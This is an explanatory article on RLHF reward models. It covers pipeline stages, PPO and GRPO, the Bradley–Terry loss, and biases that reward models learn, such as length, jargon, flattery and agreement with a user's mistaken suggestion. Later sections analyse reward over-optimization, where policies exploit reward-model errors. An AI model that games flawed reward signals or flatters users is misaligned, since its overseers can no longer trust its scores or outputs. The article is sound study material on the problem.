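# The reward model in RLHF: its place in the pipeline, why training pushes hardest against it, and how to inspect it

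## Where the reward model sits in the training pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and changes so that high rewards become more frequent. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. A summary or a piece of advice has no built-in score for quality, so RLHF uses a second neural network, the reward model, to provide one. People compare responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It can then give any response a single number that stands in for a human verdict.

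OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced ChatGPT, and most of the leading chat models since have used it in some form. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats it as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers can be checked and so needs no reward model. The recipe OpenAI published in 2022 no longer covers all of post-training, but the reward model's job is easiest to see there.

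Before the design was used for chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, a network fitted a reward to those choices, and the agent maximized that reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. People kept comparing clips while the agent trained, so the reward network kept changing too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with comparisons collected in large batches and retraining in between. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,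 2022) then applied it to all kinds of instructions that users had typed into OpenAI's public interface. The three-stage recipe took its standard form with the resulting InstructGPT models.

### The three stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model answers questions where the raw model would just continue the text.

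In the second stage, the contractors ranked responses instead of writing them. They ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model whose final layer, which normally produces next-word probabilities, is replaced with one that produces a single number, the score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. Because training uses only the difference between the two scores, the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

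The third stage, policy optimization, used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy, meaning the language model being trained, starts as the supervised fine-tuned model. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. The contractors' rankings affect the policy only through the reward model.

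The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy is used to measure how far the policy has moved. The reward model is usually initialized from the SFT model too. InstructGPT's reward model started from a different fine-tuned GPT-3, mostly for historical reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues found similar results either way. The reward model from the second stage scores responses and also supplies the initial weights of the value network.

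In the InstructGPT project, the reward model also influenced an earlier stage, the training of the SFT models. Judged by loss on unseen examples, these models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes raised both the reward model's score and human ratings. The team therefore chose its final SFT models by reward-model score, which predicted human preference better than loss did.

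The second and third stages can repeat, with new comparisons between responses from the latest policy. In practice, most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from SFT models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained mostly on responses from before reinforcement learning, but was used to score responses generated during it.

### One prompt through one step of PPO

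The classic recipe uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit summary pipeline with open models and published the networks' outputs along the way, so readers can follow a single prompt with real scores. One example prompt is a post by a 22-year-old who lives with a girlfriend of five years, has developed feelings for a friend, and wants those feelings to stop.

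The policy first generates a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. This sampled response is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning terms, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode. Lambert points out that this is much simpler than a game, where every move changes the position from which the next move starts.

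Next the reward model processes the post and the finished summary together. It produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end-of-text marker is a valid score, because training adjusted only that one. In one rollout that Huang and colleagues show, the earlier numbers fall as low as −7.04, while the final score is 0.65. For the post about the girlfriend, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored the SFT model's summary at −3.42, the poster's own summary at −1.66, and a PPO-trained policy's summary at 2.87. A response without an end-of-text marker has no valid score, so the implementation assigns it a fixed −1, which also discourages rambling.

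The reference model, the frozen copy of the starting policy, then processes the same summary and computes how probable each token would have been before reinforcement learning began. From the two sets of probabilities comes a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

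where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response the logarithm can be negative, when the policy happens to draw something the reference model found more likely. Its average over the policy's responses never is. That average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here in units of nats. The goal of the whole stage is therefore to maximize expected reward minus β times KL:

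$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

An example with invented numbers shows what β does. Suppose the reward model scores one summary 2.0 and another 2.5, and the log-ratio is 10 nats for the first and 30 for the second. If each summary is forty tokens long, the policy makes each token about 1.3 times as likely as the reference model does, on average, in the first summary and about 2.1 times as likely in the second. With β at 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, the first summary's total is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the second's is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, so the first ranks higher even though the reward model scored it lower. With β at 0.02, the InstructGPT setting, the totals are 1.8 and 1.9, so the second ranks higher.

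Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. How well it does the second is an empirical question.

The code applies the penalty at every token but adds the score only at the end, so most of a rollout's rewards are small and the last one is large. The total alone isn't enough to assign credit, because 1.5 is a good result for a post that is hard to summarize but a poor one for a post where nearly every summary earns 3. The value network therefore predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO uses the advantage, which is roughly the reward received minus the reward predicted. If the prediction for this post was 1.2, then at β = 0.05 the first summary has an advantage of +0.3 and the second −0.2. The full calculation, generalized advantage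 estimation, blends the predictions at successive tokens to give each token its own advantage. Because the value network starts as a copy of the reward model and then learns to anticipate its scores, Huang and colleagues describe the result as in effect a reward model for every token.

Last comes the update. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, by maximizing for each token

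$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here A_t is the advantage and ρ_t is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. With ε at 0.2, the usual choice, a token with positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20 per cent more likely, and one with negative advantage brings no further gain once it is 20 per cent less likely. Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it restrains only how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch of rollouts. The KL penalty restrains the total movement since the stage began, which can still become large over many small clipped updates.

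The value network is updated at the same time, so that its predictions move closer to the rewards actually received. The reward model stays fixed, because retraining it would require new human comparisons. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, or 500 rounds of this cycle. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in next-word training on GPT-3's original data, because PPO alone had worsened the policy's results on several public benchmarks.

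### The four networks

PPO keeps up to four large networks in play at once, which is the main reason for its expense.

| Network | During policy optimization | Input | Output | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Updated | The prompt and the tokens generated so far | Probabilities for the next token | SFT model |
| Value network | Updated | The prompt and the response up to each token | Predicted reward still to come | Reward model |
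| Reference model | Frozen | The prompt and the policy's response | Probability of each token before reinforcement learning | SFT model |
| Reward model | Frozen | The prompt and the finished response | One score | SFT model with a new output layer, trained on comparisons |

The four models need not be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, value network and reward model the same size. InstructGPT used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to score outputs from policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. Training a reward model that large had proved unstable, and running one inside PPO would have taken far more compute.

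Writers do not always count the reward model among PPO's parts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists only the policy, the reference model and the value network for the standard version. Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe the reward model as part of the environment, which supplies prompts and returns rewards. This describes the algorithm accurately, because PPO takes the score as given, as it would the points in a game. However, the reward model's score is an estimate that can be wrong, whereas a game's points are correct by definition.

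No other part of the training loop would reveal such an error. The value network learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. The reference model only measures how unusual a response is, which is weak evidence of its quality.

### GRPO: a group average in place of the value network

Many newer systems drop the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid two problems with it. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it must make a prediction at every token while the score arrives only at the last. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean,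 divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that same advantage. For example, four responses with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the training objective instead of a deduction from the reward. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a general-purpose model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

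When every response in a GRPO group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group affects the policy only through the KL term. This happens often with a check that returns only right or wrong. A reward model returns a continuous score and will rarely produce an exact tie, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between its scores. Scores of 2.00, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.02 yield the same advantages as 1, 1, 3 and 3, so a meaningless difference can move the policy as much as a large one. GRPO removes the value network, but training still depends just as much on the source of the scores.

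### Over-optimization and overfitting

Over-optimization begins when further training still raises the reward model's score (the proxy score) but the gold score has started to fall. The gold score measures real quality, using human judges or whatever an experiment treats as the truth. Over-optimization happens because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so training for high scores favors responses it overrates as well as those it rates correctly.

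*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents this as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The idea comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, and the modern wording comes from Keith Hoskin in 1996.

Ordinary overfitting is a different failure from over-optimization, although Gao and colleagues point out that the same law covers it, with the score on a finite training sample as the measure. A reward model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training comparisons and then predicts new comparisons of the same kind badly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, and they fixed this by keeping the pairs from each prompt together. The standard test for overfitting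 is to check the reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out from training. A reward model can pass that test and still be over-optimized, because the held-out comparisons come from the same sources as the training data, while the policy changes during training and starts to produce responses unlike those in either set.

Two of the smaller runs by Huang and colleagues are an example of this. The policies, with 1 billion parameters each, ended up about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, yet they still scored higher on the training objective than the other runs. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time, against nearly 80 per cent for the best of the larger policies. The policies had started running whole sentences together without spaces.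 The reward model behind these runs was weak before training began. It picked the preferred summary in only about 63 per cent of the held-out test comparisons and agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The failure may therefore be partly due to the poor reward model, and not only to how hard the training pushed on it.

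## Training the reward model on human comparisons

Training a reward model starts with responses for people to compare, usually sampled from the SFT model. In the InstructGPT project, about four fifths of the prompts for this stage came from OpenAI's users, and contractors wrote the rest. A contractor rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, then ranked all the responses to that prompt, with ties allowed. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties and trained the reward model only on the rankings, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

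### The scalar head and the loss

At every token, a language model converts the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden vector. A reward model's output layer, the scalar head, produces a single score from this vector using one set of weights *w*, with one weight for each number. GPT-3's original output layer has about 50,000 such sets, one for each token in its vocabulary. The score is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$, where *h* is the hidden vector at the end of the response and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the head and the layers beneath it together until preferred and rejected responses tend to lie at different points along one direction. Because the score is a simple weighted sum, the head is a natural place to look for what drives it.

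To turn scores into predictions about people's choices, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is

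$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap of 1 gives a predicted preference of about 73 per cent and a loss of about 0.31. If training widens the gap to 2, the prediction rises to 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13. The last column of the table shows the slope of the loss, which is how strongly a single comparison pushes the two scores apart.

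| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted preference | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The loss is effective because pairs that the model ranks wrongly change the model most, but pairs with a wrong label also have a large effect. If the model correctly scores one response 2 points above the other, one contrary label shrinks that gap about seven times as strongly as one correct label widens it. The gap stops changing when these effects balance, so it settles at 2 when 88 per cent of raters choose one response and 12 per cent choose the other.

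A score gap therefore estimates how lopsided the raters' vote would be, which may differ from how much better one response is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the gap for that pair can be large. If only some raters notice a dangerous error in a medical answer, the gap will be small.

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the poem isn't necessarily the better response. InstructGPT shifts all scores by one constant so that the demonstrations average zero, but this doesn't remove the offsets that training produced between prompts. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*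 (2026) warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of utility.

### What limits accuracy

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time (± 1.5 points), and a separate group that supplied none agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6 per cent, so most of what they learned carried over to new people from the same hiring pool.

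The rate at which raters agree with each other does not determine the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on their labels. If 84 per cent of raters would choose the more popular response in every pair, two raters picked at random agree about 73 per cent of the time, and a model that always chose the popular response would match 84 per cent of labels. If raters are instead unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree about 73 per cent of the time, but no model could match more than about 73 per cent of their labels. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4 per cent accuracy, could therefore have been close to the best possible or more than ten points short of it, depending on how disagreement was spread across pairs.

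*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates rater disagreement caused by noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement inherent to the task, which arises because people want different things. The Bradley–Terry loss treats both the same way. When raters split evenly, the model learns a reward gap of zero, whether they were careless or belonged to two camps with firm opposing views.

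Careful, consistent labels can still miss what the developer wants. While collecting InstructGPT's training comparisons, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Agreement rates would not reveal this mismatch, since contractors can agree perfectly while following the wrong priority.

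Public datasets vary widely in quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6 per cent of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF (a large set of chatbot conversations from Anthropic), and 48 per cent in SHP (which derives preferences from votes on Reddit). An estimation procedure flagged these labels, but nobody confirmed each one as a mistake, and some are probably differences of taste.

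Random labeling errors do limited harm. If a fifth of labels flip at random, a pair of responses whose reward gap should be 2 ends up with a gap of about 1. The better response still scores higher, though the model needs more data to learn the order. In real data, errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and errors that consistently favor some feature of a response do not average out.

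More data helps only if the data is good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, separately and pooled, and none matched a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) found that combining two established mixtures beat using either alone, whichever language model the training started from. The starting model also mattered a great deal. On mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed those built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data also reduce over-optimization.

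### How length, confidence and flattery get into the score

A comparison records which response the rater preferred, but not why. If the preferred answer in a dataset is always both more accurate and longer, a rule that scores accuracy and a rule that counts words fit the data equally well. Only pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate can distinguish the two rules. Without such pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length, which is much easier for a network to detect than accuracy.

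Real datasets show the same tendency, but less strongly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones. This tendency is hard to remove because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. In one experiment the paper reports, two methods of breaking the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer response.

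Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether small biases in the training data become large ones in the reward model. They chose five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result back to a plain version, so that the model had written both responses in each pair. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs.

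The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and for vagueness. The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with the models' choices (+0.36). In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one response used jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4 per cent of the time. The models trained on data with this faint preference favored jargon far more than the human judges did.

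A correlation between data and behavior could have another cause, so the team also added comparisons in which an answer with the exaggerated feature lost. Further training on these cut the average disagreement to 32.5 per cent, which suggests that the training comparisons are at least part of the cause. Preference for a feature is not always an error. The reward models strongly favored lists, but so did the human judges, and disagreement over lists was only about 15 per cent.

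People sometimes like flattery or confident mistakes, which makes their votes an imperfect standard. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Four of the models were at or near the top of current rankings. To measure the effect of tone, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Between two wrong answers, all five models preferred the one without the hedge.

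To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The model should never have switched to the user's answer. The best of the five models switched 24 per cent of the time, and the worst, an older model, switched 63 per cent of the time.

The length results were less predictable. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 or 480 words. The older model favored the long version. Developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove a preference for length, but this overcorrected. Those models penalized the long version and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

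Written guidance for the judge does not necessarily keep such features out. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the Gemma language model supplied the preferences, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages telling users what they want to hear. The reward model fitted to those preferences had a visible weight for each kind of behavior, and the weight for telling users what they want to hear was still positive.

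### Held-out accuracy and results after training

These biases may not lower the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, because those comparisons share the biases of the training data. A reward model that scores answers by word count can do well on both sets and still fail once the policy starts to produce long, empty answers. Accuracy is an average over the test pairs, so it gives little weight to a mistake that is rare among them but common in later rollouts. Testing on new comparisons between those rollouts would reduce this problem, but the standard test uses old comparisons.

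In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they computed how accurately the proxy reproduced the gold model's rankings, then optimized a policy against the proxy. They measured the policy's gain in score from the gold model as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

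They optimized with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. More accurate reward models tended to give better results, but models of similar accuracy led to quite different ones. As best-of-n selection grew stronger, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but dropped under nearly every proxy with another, even at comparable accuracy.

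Wen and colleagues also calculated how real quality would change with proxy score if the proxy's errors were pure random noise, with true scores and noise both following a bell curve. Under that assumption, if the proxy ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to half a point of real quality on average. At 90 per cent, it corresponds to about nine tenths of a point. Real quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall as the score rose. The observed falls therefore suggest errors of another kind, which an accuracy figure does not distinguish from noise.

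Wen and colleagues found that taking test responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve prediction, though they sampled the policy before optimization. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one, which fits the idea that the reward model's accuracy matters most on the kinds of responses the policy moves toward in training. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because flipped labels add random errors, while people's shared tastes add systematic ones.

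Public benchmarks have had the same difficulty. RewardBench, the first widely used one, asks a reward model to choose the better of two responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that by late 2024, higher RewardBench scores among the top models went with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench 2 is a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier test had used. Each prompt usually comes with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

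Malik and colleagues tested how well the new benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in its two uses, choosing among responses and training a policy with PPO. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, benchmark score and average performance on seven other tests had a correlation of 0.87. For PPO, the team trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but suitably matched reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The team reported each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

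Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. In one such pairing, the reward model began as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and the policy came from the Tulu family, which shares only Llama's base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-ranked reward model's recipe to their own model and prompts rather than download the finished one. A high rank also does not rule out learned biases. The top-ranked model, a Skywork model that scored 84.1 per cent, is one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and it favoured agreement with the mistaken user 31 per cent of the time.

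Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer one reason why a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy, which is that the damage an error does depends on the policy. In a simplified mathematical setting with a single prompt, they prove that some errors are harmless and others speed up learning. For example, a reward model that underrates a mediocre but common response can keep the policy from getting stuck on it. Wrong scores for responses that the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect. This result gives little protection against rare exploits over a long run, because it requires the starting probability of those responses to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

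Shang and colleagues used the theory to build versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to errors likely to harm a particular policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated more strongly with results after RLHF than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

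## Why more optimization is aimed at the reward model than at any other part

An error in the reward model does no harm as long as the policy never produces the affected responses. Reinforcement learning makes those responses hard to avoid, because every update moves the policy toward whatever has scored well. The claim that the reward model is under more of this pressure than any other part of the pipeline depends on the order in which the parts are trained.

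The reward model is trained first and frozen when policy optimization starts, so it keeps overrating the same things through hundreds of rounds of rollouts. Suppose it gives two points too many to answers that open by praising the question. Those answers tend to get positive advantages, so the next batch contains more of them. A human rater might tire of the praise and start marking it down, but the frozen reward model keeps adding the same two points.

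Each update to the policy's weights in this stage is a step toward a higher score from the reward model, so the reward model is the part that training optimizes against. The policy is still the most heavily optimized network in one sense, because its weights keep changing throughout the stage.

### Counting both sides in InstructGPT

Human labels and rollouts were similar in volume for InstructGPT, based on the details in the appendix by Ouyang and colleagues. The imbalance in InstructGPT's training therefore can't be explained by having far fewer labels than rollouts.

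| | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 33,207 | 31,144 |
| Responses | 133,000–299,000, ranked by contractors | 256,000, scored by the reward model |
| Human comparisons | 0.2–1.2 million pairs | None |
| Weight updates | About 520 | 4,000 |
| Source of the responses | Mostly SFT models | The policy itself, as it changed |

The ranges come from the size of the rankings, which covered four to nine responses each before the team dropped ties. The number of pairs overstates how much the reward model could learn from people, because pairs from one ranking overlap. Once a contractor has placed A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs but at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orderings. Over the whole dataset, that is about 150,000 to 610,000 such answers.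 Even by this measure, the reward model learned from roughly as many human judgements as the policy later received scores.

The two columns differ in timing. The reward model's updates all came before the first rollout. The policy's 4,000 updates came afterwards, eight for each batch of 512 rollouts, and with each batch the scored responses moved a little further from the kind that contractors had ranked. Extra passes over the old comparisons would not have helped, since Ouyang and colleagues found that more than one pass quickly made the reward model overfit.

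The team also used the same reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each policy trained on 256,000 rollouts, so the reward model scored at least 768,000 in all. Each run started afresh, but it could still exploit errors in the reward model that earlier runs had not exploited. The team also optimized against the reward model when preparing baselines. For one baseline, two team members each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of a prompt so that plain GPT-3 would follow instructions. The team chose the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. It used the same score to choose checkpoints for two further baselines, which were trained on public instruction datasets.

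Even after all this optimization, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar verdicts. A policy can therefore be trained against a frozen reward model for a quarter of a million rollouts and still end up much better than it was. The asymmetry lets errors accumulate, but how soon they outweigh the gains depends on the reward model and on how far training goes.

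### What the policy can gain from the other two networks

The reference model also contributes to the reward, through the KL penalty, but it is not a target in the way the reward model is. The average penalty is never below zero, so training can reduce it by staying close to the reference model but can't turn it into extra reward. The penalty also has no mistakenly high scores for training to exploit, because it is meant to measure distance from the reference model and does exactly that.

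The KL penalty can be a weak restraint. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's outputs are of a certain kind. If training made the policy produce only that kind, in the same relative proportions as before, the KL divergence would be the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be 0.14 points of reward. If the reward model overrates such responses by a full point, that error is about seven times the penalty. The penalty also grows slowly with rarity, so it would only double for responses that start at one in a million.

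Errors in the value network can push the policy in the wrong direction, but they don't last. Suppose the network predicts too little reward for summaries that begin with the poster's age. These summaries then do better than predicted, so their advantages come out too high and the policy produces more of them. The value network now trains on the rewards those summaries actually received, its prediction rises, and the extra advantage disappears. The more the error changes the policy, the more data there is to correct it. When the reward model overrates a response, the policy also produces more responses like it, but this leads to no new labels, so the error remains.

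### How selection favors errors

The effect of searching for high scores is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, because the policy doesn't change. Gao and colleagues found over-optimization with this method as well as with reinforcement learning. In one case from Wen and colleagues' calculation, the proxy ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly and half of any gain in its score is real, so true quality and noise vary equally. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy score of about 2.5, of which 1.25 is real quality and 1.25 is noise. The best of 1,000 has an average score of about 4.6, of which about 2.3 is real quality. Selection here favours errors as much as quality, but choosing from more responses still yields better ones.

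The result changes if the reward model has a rare, large flaw. Suppose one response in a thousand has a feature that adds 10 points to its proxy score but lowers its true quality by 5. Whenever such a response is among the *n*, it is almost always selected.

| Responses sampled | Chance that a flawed one is among them | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true quality, no flaw | Average true quality, with the flaw |
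|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 2.3 | −2.2 |

At 16 responses the flaw hardly matters. True quality peaks at around 40 responses, and at 1,000 it is well below that of a response picked at random, even though the average proxy score is the highest yet. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise faster while the responses got worse.

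A standard accuracy test would miss this flaw. About one pair in 500 contains a flawed response, and the proxy gets nearly all of those pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy from 75 per cent to about 74.85 per cent. The margin of error on InstructGPT's reward model accuracy was 0.4 points, more than twice that drop.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the flawed responses at one in a thousand however often it selects them, but reinforcement learning makes them more common. With batches of 512, the first batch has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the first five together have a 92 per cent chance. When one appears, its reward is far above the normal range. In a GRPO group of 64, a single flawed response with a proxy score of 10 would have an advantage of about 5, while most of the others would fall between −1 and +1. The update makes such responses more likely, so later batches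 contain more of them and later updates reinforce them further.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the size of the flaw. A flaw that added only one point to the proxy score would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise, and the policy would learn to exploit it slowly. A flaw can also be so rare at first that a training run of ordinary length never encounters it. Shang and colleagues proved that such flaws are harmless in their simplified setting.

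### Why teams freeze the reward model

Retraining the reward model throughout the run could correct errors that a frozen one cannot, but the main obstacle is how slowly people produce labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour, even when each clip lasts less than two seconds. Chatbot answers take longer to read and may need checking. InstructGPT's training had 500 rounds, and pausing for new rankings after each one would have taken up most of the run.

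Freezing the reward model also keeps the training target fixed. When the reward model changes, the value network's predictions become out of date, and a rise in the average score may come from a better policy or from a reward model that now scores everything higher. Ibarz and colleagues retrained their reward model throughout and had to rescale its output every 100,000 steps, because reinforcement learning with deep networks is very sensitive to the size of the reward. A fixed reward model also lets a team compare runs, which Ouyang and colleagues cited as an advantage of using one reward model for policies of every size.

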